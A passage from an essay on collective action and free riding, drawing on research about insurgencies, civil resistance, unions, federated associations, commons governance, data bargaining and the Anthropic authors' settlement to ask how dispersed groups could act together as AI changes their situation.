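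In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. They argued that soldiers who marched on foot and bought or took their food locally dealt with villagers every day and learned who was who. After the First World War, armies increasingly traveled in vehicles and drew supplies from their own bases, so they lost much of this contact. Foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had outside support were also more likely to lose. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, and the one that patrolled more on foot learned more about its area. But the divisions served in different regions, so vehicles may not account for the whole difference.

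Many of the weaker sides in these wars were not dispersed. North Vietnam had a single leadership and about 256,000 troops. Its victory is evidence that a small organized side can outlast a much larger one, but it is weak evidence about people who have no shared leadership.

### Unarmed campaigns

Protest movements are a closer comparison, since most participants can't be ordered to take part. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared armed and unarmed campaigns in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and sought to overthrow a regime. They counted a campaign as successful if it reached its goal within a year of its peak, without material aid from abroad. More than half of the unarmed campaigns succeeded, compared with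 about a quarter of the armed ones.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended by 2019.

| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Unarmed campaigns succeeded most often in the 1990s, when 65% reached their goals. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The lab probably uses a narrower set of movements or a stricter test of success.

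The wars and the campaigns are also selected samples. A conflict needs about 1,000 battle deaths a year to count as a war, and a campaign needs 1,000 participants, so neither list includes populations whose members all stay at home. The 51% is therefore the success rate of groups that had already overcome much of their free-rider problem, and it doesn't measure how many groups never did.

Size matters after that point too. Chenoweth found that governments almost always gave way once 3.5% of the population joined a campaign's largest event. According to Harvard Magazine, movements in Bahrain and Brunei failed despite reaching that level, which in the United States would take nearly 12 million people. Campaigns' average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

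Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves best explain their declining success. They rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which disrupt an economy and can win concessions sooner. Many gather quickly through social media, as the Gezi Park protesters did, and have the same trouble negotiating afterwards. The technology also helps the police identify them. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had violent fringes, up from about a third in earlier decades, and such fringes tend to bring harsher repression and lose a movement sympathy. If AI assistants make it even easier to gather a crowd, they may add to the kind of mobilization that has been working less well.

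### Why anyone joins a rebellion

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1971 that revolutions are an extreme case of Olson's problem, because people who contribute can be killed.

Rebel groups have got around this in several ways. Some offer rewards that only supporters receive, or local benefits that arrive quickly. Samuel Popkin's *The Rational Peasant* (1979) describes how organizers in Vietnam won villagers' trust with small projects before asking for sacrifices. But Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) argues that groups with money from minerals or foreign sponsors fill up with recruits who want a share of it and who treat civilians worse.

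Other groups recruit by force. When Macartan Humphreys and Weinstein surveyed former fighters in Sierra Leone, nearly nine in ten of those from the main rebel group said it had abducted them.

Friends also influence whether people take part. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to spend the summer of 1964 registering Black voters in Mississippi, where volunteers faced beatings and murder. Both those who went and those who withdrew believed in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other volunteers and to civil rights groups. Some people take part without any of these inducements. Elisabeth Wood found that many poor farmers in El Salvador supported the rebels even though neighbors who stayed out could get land too. She attributed this to moral outrage and pride in taking part.

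In *How “Free” is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) questioned whether free riding is as easy in a civil war as the theory assumes. They argued that war imposes heavy costs on everyone in an area, including those who joined neither side, and that staying out can be as dangerous as fighting. They drew on records of an American program against the Vietnamese communists and regional evidence from the Greek civil war. The article opens with the writer Primo Levi's memory of his partisan band in Italy, which attracted people looking for "a hiding place, a fire, a pair of shoes".

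The argument depends on how well the army can tell rebels from bystanders. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 people are rebels and the army detains 50 people.

| Share of detainees who are rebels | A rebel's risk of detention | A bystander's risk of detention |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the army is guessing) | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 45% | 0.6% |

If the army is guessing whom to target, a bystander gains no safety by staying out, and the rebels can at least offer protection. If it is right nine times in ten, staying out is about 80 times as safe as joining. A government with good information can therefore restore the incentive to free ride. But indiscriminate force doesn't always drive people towards the rebels. In a 2009 study of Chechnya, Lyall found that after Russian artillery shelled villages more or less at random, insurgent attacks from those villages fell by about a quarter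 relative to similar villages that weren't shelled.

### Rebels have staff problems too

A rebel group that finds recruits still has to control them. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), Jacob Shapiro used economists' theory of principals and agents, along with captured internal documents, to study clandestine violent groups. Leaders have to delegate to members who may want more violence than is politically useful, or who spend the group's money on themselves. Monitoring and disciplining these members creates weaknesses that governments can exploit, because supervision takes messages and records that the police may find.

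Some groups keep accounts anyway. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, emailed a cell in Yemen to scold it for a vague expense report and ask why it had bought a new fax machine when it already had old ones. The message became public after American forces drove al-Qaeda out of Afghanistan and a journalist acquired one of its computers.

The problem is worse for underground groups. A government or firm can keep full records of what its staff do, while an underground group has to give up either control or secrecy. AI workers would widen the gap, because the logs that let an owner supervise them would be especially dangerous for a clandestine group to keep. A legal association like the professionals' could also keep full records, as long as its members had no reason to fear the firm would see those records.

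### Would the public still tire of the war?

Stronger sides have often lost because people at home wanted the war to end. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that a great power fighting a small one has little at stake, while the small one is fighting to survive. Setbacks therefore turn the great power's voters, or rival members of its elite, against the war. Mack applied this to Vietnam, where the United States withdrew without losing on the battlefield.

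If casualties drive this opposition, replacing soldiers with machines could weaken it. John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties rose tenfold. By that rule, a government that cut casualties by 90% by replacing most of its soldiers would keep about 15 points more support.

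But things other than casualties also wear people out. American forces in Afghanistan had no combat deaths from February 2020 to August 2021, partly because of an agreement with the Taliban, and the United States still left. Democracies may also be less fragile than Mack's argument implies. Zhukov examined almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely to defeat them, though the strength of the result depended on how strictly he defined success.

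The argument gives little hope to people who oppose their own rulers. A foreign army can go home, but a government that loses to its own population may lose everything, so it has as much at stake as its opponents. The platform's owners are like these rulers because they have $20 million a year at stake and no public to answer to.

### Would the army still be short of information?

In civil wars, governments have generally relied on people to tell them who their enemies are. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, distinguishes what people prefer from what they do, because a villager may favor the rebels and still inform on them. A government that can identify faces and phones depends less on informers and may recover some of the local knowledge that Lyall and Wilson thought armies had lost.

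The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched local unrest to government purchases of facial-recognition technology. According to ScienceBlog, the study covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million procurement contracts. Areas with more unrest later bought more of the technology, and those purchases reduced subsequent unrest. Fewer people protest in bad weather, so to separate this effect from others, the study compared how much unrest followed similar weather in places with more and less of the technology. MIT News reports that the purchases also increased the country's capacity for innovation, making the cycle self-reinforcing.

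The count of unrest relies on news reports, so some of the decline may reflect less coverage. The purchases also went to police forces that already controlled their streets, and a camera network is harder to run in a contested countryside. The United States had surveillance drones and biometric databases in Afghanistan and still lost. Surveillance also did not stop the protests of November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns after a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although the economy and the spread of the virus also pushed it to do so. Police later used phone data and cameras to find some of the participants.

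Surveillance may harm a protest most before a crowd forms. If a few hundred bold people have to act before thousands of others will follow, as in Schelling's account of thresholds, a government that finds those few hundred can prevent the whole protest. An AI assistant that tells its user how many others are ready to act needs data on who those people are, so a government that can read the data gets a list of whom to detain.

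### Would anyone still refuse an order?

Unarmed campaigns have often won because soldiers, police or officials stopped obeying. In 2000, Serbian police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on protesters who wanted President Slobodan Milošević to leave office. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd, according to Harvard Magazine.

Such defections have become rarer even without automation. Chenoweth told the magazine that governments now train forces to resist sympathy for protesters, purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and sometimes borrow foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have met some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006, although mass killings have become less common. A force of machines would end such defections, because machines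 have no friends or relatives among the protesters. Whether a developer could train them to refuse unlawful orders is a separate question.

Guerrillas also depend on the other side's restraint, since they leave their families and farms within its reach. In 1900 Boer commanders in South Africa chose to keep fighting as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. Arreguín-Toft found that stronger sides tend to win when they answer guerrilla war with systematic attacks on civilians. Soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out such attacks, and the public sometimes learns of them from those who took part.

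Regimes also depend on people outside the security forces. White business owners in South Africa publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and international sanctions. Chenoweth advises movements that can't win over the security forces to concentrate on economic elites, and has found that even a movement with few participants can set off a series of defections if it chooses its targets well. Pressure on economic elites would still work against a ruler with automated forces who relied on other people for money, chips or electricity. It would fail if the ruler's own AI systems supplied those too, but no government is close to that.

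### Cheap weapons for the weaker side

New technology has also helped the weaker side. One explanation for the trend in Arreguín-Toft's table is that modern small arms spread to poorer countries and made conquest harder. He thought this explained the trend well but was a less convincing explanation of why strong sides lose. The historian Audrey Kurth Cronin argued in *Power to the People* (2020) that technologies sold openly and cheaply to the public reach small violent groups quickly, and that these groups adapt them in ways their inventors did not expect.

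In October 2023, an alliance of three armed groups in Myanmar began an offensive in which small commercial drones helped it overrun scores of army posts. The army responded by buying many drones of its own, and by 2025 it had retaken some of the towns it had lost. Cheap weapons mainly help whoever uses them first, and a government can afford more of them once it catches up. If AI lets drones fly without pilots, the number a side can use will depend less on how many people support it, which would weaken one of the few advantages of a large population.

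Ukraine has used cheap drones to hold off a much larger army, but it is a state that can use taxes and conscription to limit free riding. The groups in Myanmar had commanders, territory and income before they had drones. A dispersed population would first need people willing to fight and an accepted way to decide what to fight for.

AI might help an unarmed movement more directly. Chenoweth's lab has been studying whether AI tools can help organizers plan strategy and identify which of a regime's allies are most likely to waver. Chenoweth also stresses the slower method of James Lawson, the civil rights strategist who trained the volunteers for the Nashville lunch-counter sit-ins. Lawson spent months listening to people in their homes before planning an action.

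## Which kinds of association let large populations act together?

Lawson could train volunteers for the Nashville sit-ins partly because people already knew one another through the city's Black churches and colleges. The platform's professionals have no such network. Olson thought a large group could still get its members to contribute, either by offering selective incentives or by forming a *federated association*, a large body built from small local groups whose members can see who does their share.

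### Rewards that only members get

Suppose the professionals' association sells its members insurance against suspension from the platform. Each policy costs $280 a year to provide. The association charges $300 and puts the $20 difference into campaigns. If 30,000 professionals buy the policy because they want the cover, the association has $600,000 for campaigns, enough for a 30% chance of reversing the fee.

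The economist George Stigler pointed out a weakness in this arrangement in 1974. A rival insurer with no campaign to support can sell the same policy for $280. If c is the rival's price and a is what the association's advantages are worth to a member, the most it can charge is

D = c + a

An association can therefore raise money for campaigns only if it has some advantage, such as its members' trust, a government subsidy or a legal privilege.

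The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, offers its members contract reviews, health insurance and discounts, according to the website that carries its *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Insurance should remain an incentive for membership longer than contract reviews, because an AI assistant could review contracts but can't pay medical bills.

### Unions that run unemployment insurance

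In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, unions run unemployment funds that the state subsidizes, an arrangement known as the Ghent system. Anders Kjellberg's *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* reports that about 70% of employees in these countries belong to a union, compared with 50% to 55% in Norway, which is otherwise very similar but has no such funds. Most Swedes may join a fund without joining the union that runs it, which weakens the incentive to join the union. At the end of 2005, one in seven members of these funds belonged to no union. But Swedish unions had the kind of advantage that Stigler's argument requires, because the only independent fund charged more than nearly all the union-run funds.

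In January 2007 a new center-right government raised the funds' fees and abolished the tax relief on fees and union dues. Most members' monthly payments rose from the equivalent of €6 or €7 after tax relief to €36 to €40. Over the next two years the unions lost 245,000 members, 8% of the total, and the share of employees in a union fell from 77% to 71%. Kjellberg found no comparable fall since the unions lost a general strike in 1909.

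Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reported that employers thought the fees explained only part of this, because workers could leave the fund and stay in the union. Membership had also been falling before 2007, though by only two points in the previous two years. Differences between occupations support Kjellberg's explanation. From July 2008 the government tied each fund's fee more closely to unemployment among its members, which raised fees most for manual workers. Between 2008 and 2010 the share of manual workers in unions fell from 71% to 69%, while the share of white-collar workers rose from 72% to 73%. The recession also hit manual workers harder, so the fees may not account for the whole difference. The lost members did not come back when the government removed the extra charge in 2014.

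### When paying becomes optional

American unions usually bargain for everyone in a workplace, including people who haven't joined, so a pay rise is a collective good for the staff. Olson noticed that more than 90% of workers would vote to make union membership compulsory, while more than 90% stayed away from union meetings. He thought this was consistent, because each worker wanted everyone to pay dues, herself included, but had little reason to spend an evening on union business.

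Until 2018, more than 20 states let public-sector unions charge nonmembers a fee for this bargaining. Mark Janus, who worked on child support cases for the state of Illinois, paid about $45 a month, or 78% of full dues. In *Janus v. AFSCME*, the Supreme Court ruled that these compulsory fees violate public employees' freedom of speech. Staying out of the union saved Janus about $150 a year before the ruling and about $685 a year after it.

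People who had paid only because it was compulsory stopped almost at once. AFSCME, the union in the case, reported about 112,000 fee payers in 2017 and about 2,200 a year later. Its members now had the same financial reason to leave, but most stayed. Wisconsin had gone further in 2011, when it ended compulsory fees for most public employees, stopped collecting dues from their pay and limited bargaining to basic wages.

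| Change | Who the figures cover | Union members before | Union members after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden raises insurance fees, 2007 | All employees | 77% (2006) | 71% (2008) |
| Wisconsin limits public-sector unions, 2011 | All employees in the state | 14.2% (2010) | 8.3% (2015) |
| *Janus* ends compulsory fees, 2018 | Public employees nationwide | 34.4% (2017) | 32.2% (2024) |

The Wisconsin figures include private companies, where a 2015 law also ended compulsory fees. Even so, the contrast with *Janus* suggests that many people will keep paying voluntarily if the union can still win them something and they have to take a step to leave. A new association has neither advantage, because people have to take a step to join and it has won nothing yet.

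### Small groups inside a large one

Suppose the professionals form 2,000 local groups of 50 people. Forty locals make up a region, and 50 regions make up the national association. The $2 million campaign then costs each region $40,000, each local $1,000 and each member $20. If one member doesn't pay, the other 49 in her local each have to pay another 41 cents, and they know whose share they are covering. If a region doesn't pay, each of the other regions owes another $816. In an undivided group of 100,000, nobody would notice one member's missing $20.

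A region still has a financial reason to free ride, because its $40,000 contribution raises the chance of success by two percentage points, which is worth only $8,000 to its members. But 50 regions can sign a pledge that binds only if all of them sign, which makes each signature decisive. If each region is 99% likely to sign, the pledge succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. The same pledge among 100,000 individuals had almost no chance of succeeding. The structure doesn't solve the problem Dixit and Olson identified, that some people never join a local.

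The American Legion, a veterans' association, shows what a federation can achieve. It had thousands of local posts when it drafted the law that became the GI Bill of 1944, which offered education, home loans and unemployment pay to veterans of the Second World War whether or not they were members. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the political scientist Theda Skocpol identified more than 50 American associations that had at some time enrolled at least 1% of adults, or of men or women. Most had local, state and national levels. Members came for company and ceremonies as well as politics, and anyone who stopped paying dues would have to explain it to friends.

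### Watching and punishing

Somebody in each local has to notice who hasn't paid and do something about it. The work is unpleasant, and each member benefits if another does it, so the group can also face a free-rider problem over enforcement.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how groups of 50 to 15,000 people managed a shared resource, such as a pasture or an irrigation system, when each user gains by taking too much. Two of the communities made monitoring worthwhile for the person who did it. Since 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel had let its residents graze only as many cows in summer as they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced the rule could keep half of every fine. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers took irrigation water in turns, so each waiting farmer had a reason to watch the one ahead of him.

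The lasting communities also tended to impose small fines for first offenses, since the offender might have made a mistake or had a bad year, and heavier fines for repeated ones. Ostrom thought most people will keep a rule if they believe others are keeping it. A small fine reassures everyone that somebody is watching, without driving the offender out. When a resource was large, communities set up nested bodies, with local groups handling local canals and a joint body handling the river.

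Laboratory results are similar. When Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner let players talk and then choose their own system of fines, the groups earned about 90% of the possible maximum, even after subtracting the cost of the fines. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found good support for Ostrom's principles overall.

Most of the communities Ostrom studied were far smaller than the group of 100,000 professionals, and many of their members had known one another all their lives. The communities could also cut an offender off from the water, whereas nobody can exclude a professional from a lower fee. But a professional's local could send her a reminder, then raise the missing payment at a meeting, and finally cancel her insurance, so the insurance can serve as a penalty as well as a reward.

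### Bargaining over information

Writers, journalists and researchers are also a dispersed population, and a single book or article makes little difference to an AI company's model. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that they should pool their rights and appoint representatives to negotiate for them. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. Producers have earned a living partly because it was hard for others to extract the value from published work, and AI makes that easy. The paper argues that if everything is public, most of the benefit goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. A trusted representative could instead release information on terms that cover payment, reporting and how a company may use the resulting model.

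Such a pool has an advantage over the fee campaign because it can pay license income only to its members. But an AI company may not need the pool, because it can use older copies, buy from people outside the pool or offer individual members a better price. Prewitt argues elsewhere that a pool has leverage only if it holds data that nobody else has. One of his examples is a public hospital system that puts a whole country's medical records under one accountable body, which then builds a medical model and shares the profits with citizens.

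Competition authorities may treat writers who bargain jointly as price-fixers, as the Supreme Court did with the lawyers who refused court appointments. Vincent and colleagues want this obstacle removed first, and they ask regulators for a "safe harbor", a rule that would shield such bargaining from prosecution. They add that US states may be able to authorize it too. They acknowledge in a footnote that collective action by workers could go too far and create "labor cartel" conditions. The version published at a 2025 conference limits the proposal to small and medium-sized producers, which reduces that risk.

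American songwriters have had a compromise of this kind for decades. ASCAP, which licenses music for its members, has operated under a court-supervised agreement with the government since 1941. Members keep the right to license their songs themselves, and a federal judge can set the price if ASCAP and a buyer can't agree. News publishers sought an exemption of their own, but their bill stalled in Congress in 2022 after a Senate committee approved it.

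Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. But the safe harbor also needs a government to act against those companies' wishes. It would require less of officials than detailed regulation, since they would only have to permit the bargaining, not run it.

### Including people by default

A class action avoids the need to recruit anyone. In US cases about money, a few people can sue for everyone in the same position, and the result binds all of them except those who opt out. A person who does nothing is therefore a participant, whereas in the fee campaign she would be a free rider.

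In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for using pirated books. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, a judge ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, but that saving more than 7 million pirated books to a central library violated authors' rights. He let the three sue as a class on behalf of other copyright owners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reported Anthropic's complaint that this put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle whatever the merits. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The class came to cover 482,460 works, so at the legal maximum of $150,000 per work Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion.

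A court-appointed administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 possible class members, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Owners filed valid opt-outs for 1,802 works, fewer than 0.4% of the total. Those who stayed in the class still had to submit a claim to get paid, and by April 2026 owners had done so for 91.3% of the works.

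The lawyers worked without a guarantee of payment and took their fee from the settlement. They valued their time at $27 million, so an owner who expected $3,000 per book would have needed about 9,000 books to justify hiring them without other owners. They first asked for $300 million, and the judge awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the award at about $2,953 an hour. Fees, expenses and the reserve for future costs come to about $272 per claimed work. In effect, each claimant paid for the campaign only after it had succeeded, and couldn't refuse to pay.

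Payments have begun. In Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed in September, the authors' lawyers expected a first installment of about $2,204 per work. In late November the novelist Courtney Milan said she had received hers and expected the rest early the following year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026). Anthropic still owes a final $450 million plus interest. No class member appealed in time. Law firms that received no share of the fee filed two appeals over it, but these do not delay the payments.

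Default inclusion also binds people who weren't paying attention. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, asked to leave the class in June 2026, nearly five months after the deadline, and the judge refused. She also overruled every objection, including those from authors who thought the payment too small. Class members also disagree with one another. NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout* reports that some authors accuse their publishers of claiming too much, and that textbook authors receive only 10% to 15% of the payment for a book.

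The authors won compensation for Anthropic's past conduct, but no lasting say over how AI companies use their work. The settlement releases only claims about that conduct, and the ruling that training can be fair use still stands. The professionals would gain less from a class action, because it requires a broken law, and the platform may be allowed to raise its fee. Even if the platform had illegally hidden the charge, an arbitration clause could stop them from suing together.

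### The state as the largest association

A democratic state also includes people by default, and it can tax them and make rules that bind the firm too. It could spend $2 million investigating the platform without asking anyone for a $20 gift, which is why Forethought favored taxation over voluntary contracts.

A legislature can also settle a fee dispute directly. In 2020 New York City capped what delivery apps could charge restaurants at 15% of an order for delivery, plus 5% for other services. The apps sued, and the city loosened the cap in 2025. Zhuoxin Li and Gang Wang studied caps in several American cities and found that independent restaurants lost orders while chains gained them, because the apps had raised delivery fees for customers and promoted the chains more. A cap can therefore hurt the people it was meant to help if the firm still controls everything else.

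The professionals would first have to get the legislature's attention, which is also a collective good. Spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, they would number about 230 in each, among more than 700,000 residents. Most of the other residents have no reason to care about the fee, and the platform's owners can afford to lobby every member who matters. A federated association helps because it can send 230 people who know one another to see their own representative. Many of the associations Skocpol studied had modeled their structure on the levels of American government, which let them put pressure on each level.

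### When the state is the opponent

Every association described here depends on law. Sweden's government weakened unions by changing one fee, and Wisconsin's weakened public-sector unions with one statute. Courts decide who may sue together, and competition authorities decide who may bargain together. A hostile firm can lobby to change these rules, and a hostile government can change them itself. If AI systems do the government's work, it needs fewer people's cooperation to enforce the change.

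Taxation may also be a weaker check on such a government. Rulers who depend on taxpayers have often had to give them a say in return. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that states with large oil revenues tend to be less democratic, partly because they can keep taxes low. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might be in a similar position. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed Ross's finding in 2011, arguing that growing oil income does not make countries less democratic when they are followed over long periods.

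Poland's Solidarity shows how much an association can do against a one-party state. It began with strikes in 1980, won legal recognition and grew to about 10 million members, organized by workplace and region. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and later banned the union. Local networks survived underground, with help from the Catholic Church, and in 1989 the government negotiated with Solidarity and lost a partly free election. By then Poland's economy was in crisis and the Soviet Union no longer used force to keep its allies in power. Solidarity's first victory also depended on shipyard workers and miners whom the government couldn't replace. If AI had staffed the yards and mines, Solidarity would have had much less leverage, however well its members were organized.

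A federal constitution divides government into parts that can oppose one another. An American state can sue the federal government or refuse to lend it police. This protection weakens if every level of government relies on the same company's AI.

### Officers with interests of their own

An association strong enough to challenge a firm can stop serving its members. The sociologist Robert Michels made this argument in *Political Parties* (1911), based largely on Germany's Social Democrats, a party committed to democracy. A large membership can't govern itself by meeting, so it hires officials. They learn how to negotiate, control the money and the newspapers, and come to depend on their salaries. Most members are glad to leave the work to them. The officials then start to protect the organization, and their own place in it, at the expense of its original aims. Michels thought this happened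 in every large organization and called it the "iron law of oligarchy".

In the fee dispute, the platform could offer to collect the association's dues automatically if the officers accept a fee rise of $150 instead of $200. The officers would gain a secure income of millions of dollars, while each member would still pay $150 more a year. Lawyers in a class action face a similar temptation to settle early, which is one reason a judge has to approve the settlement and the lawyers' fee. Most associations have no judge to review the deals their officers make.

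Michels's law has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for office for decades. Printers often socialized outside work, so an opposition could form without the leaders' help. But these conditions were unusual. The United Auto Workers gained direct elections for its top officers only after a corruption investigation had sent two former presidents to prison. In 2023 Shawn Fain won its presidency by 483 votes, and only about one in seven members returned a ballot.

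### What AI adds for members and for leaders

Rational ignorance also protects an association's officers. If an association of 100,000 people wastes $500,000, each member loses only $5, too little to justify spending an hour on the accounts. An AI assistant could make the check worth doing, and only one member needs to do it, since she can send the findings to everyone. Assistants could also compare officers' votes with their promises, or remind members of deadlines like the one Passman missed. In local groups, AI could take over a volunteer treasurer's reminders and bookkeeping, which might help more of these groups survive.

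Leaders would gain as well. They could predict which members will oppose a deal and send each a different argument for it. Because they control the records, they could also decide what members' assistants see. AI staff would let them run the association with fewer volunteers. Skocpol describes an earlier version of this change. From the 1960s, new advocacy groups hired professional staff and raised money by mail, and for many supporters membership came to mean sending a check. These groups did not need local meetings, and their supporters had few ways to object except to stop paying.

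A federation's locals have a stronger remedy against national officers they distrust if the locals collect the dues, because they can withhold the money. Software makes it easy for headquarters to bill all 100,000 members directly, which costs less but takes that remedy away from the locals.
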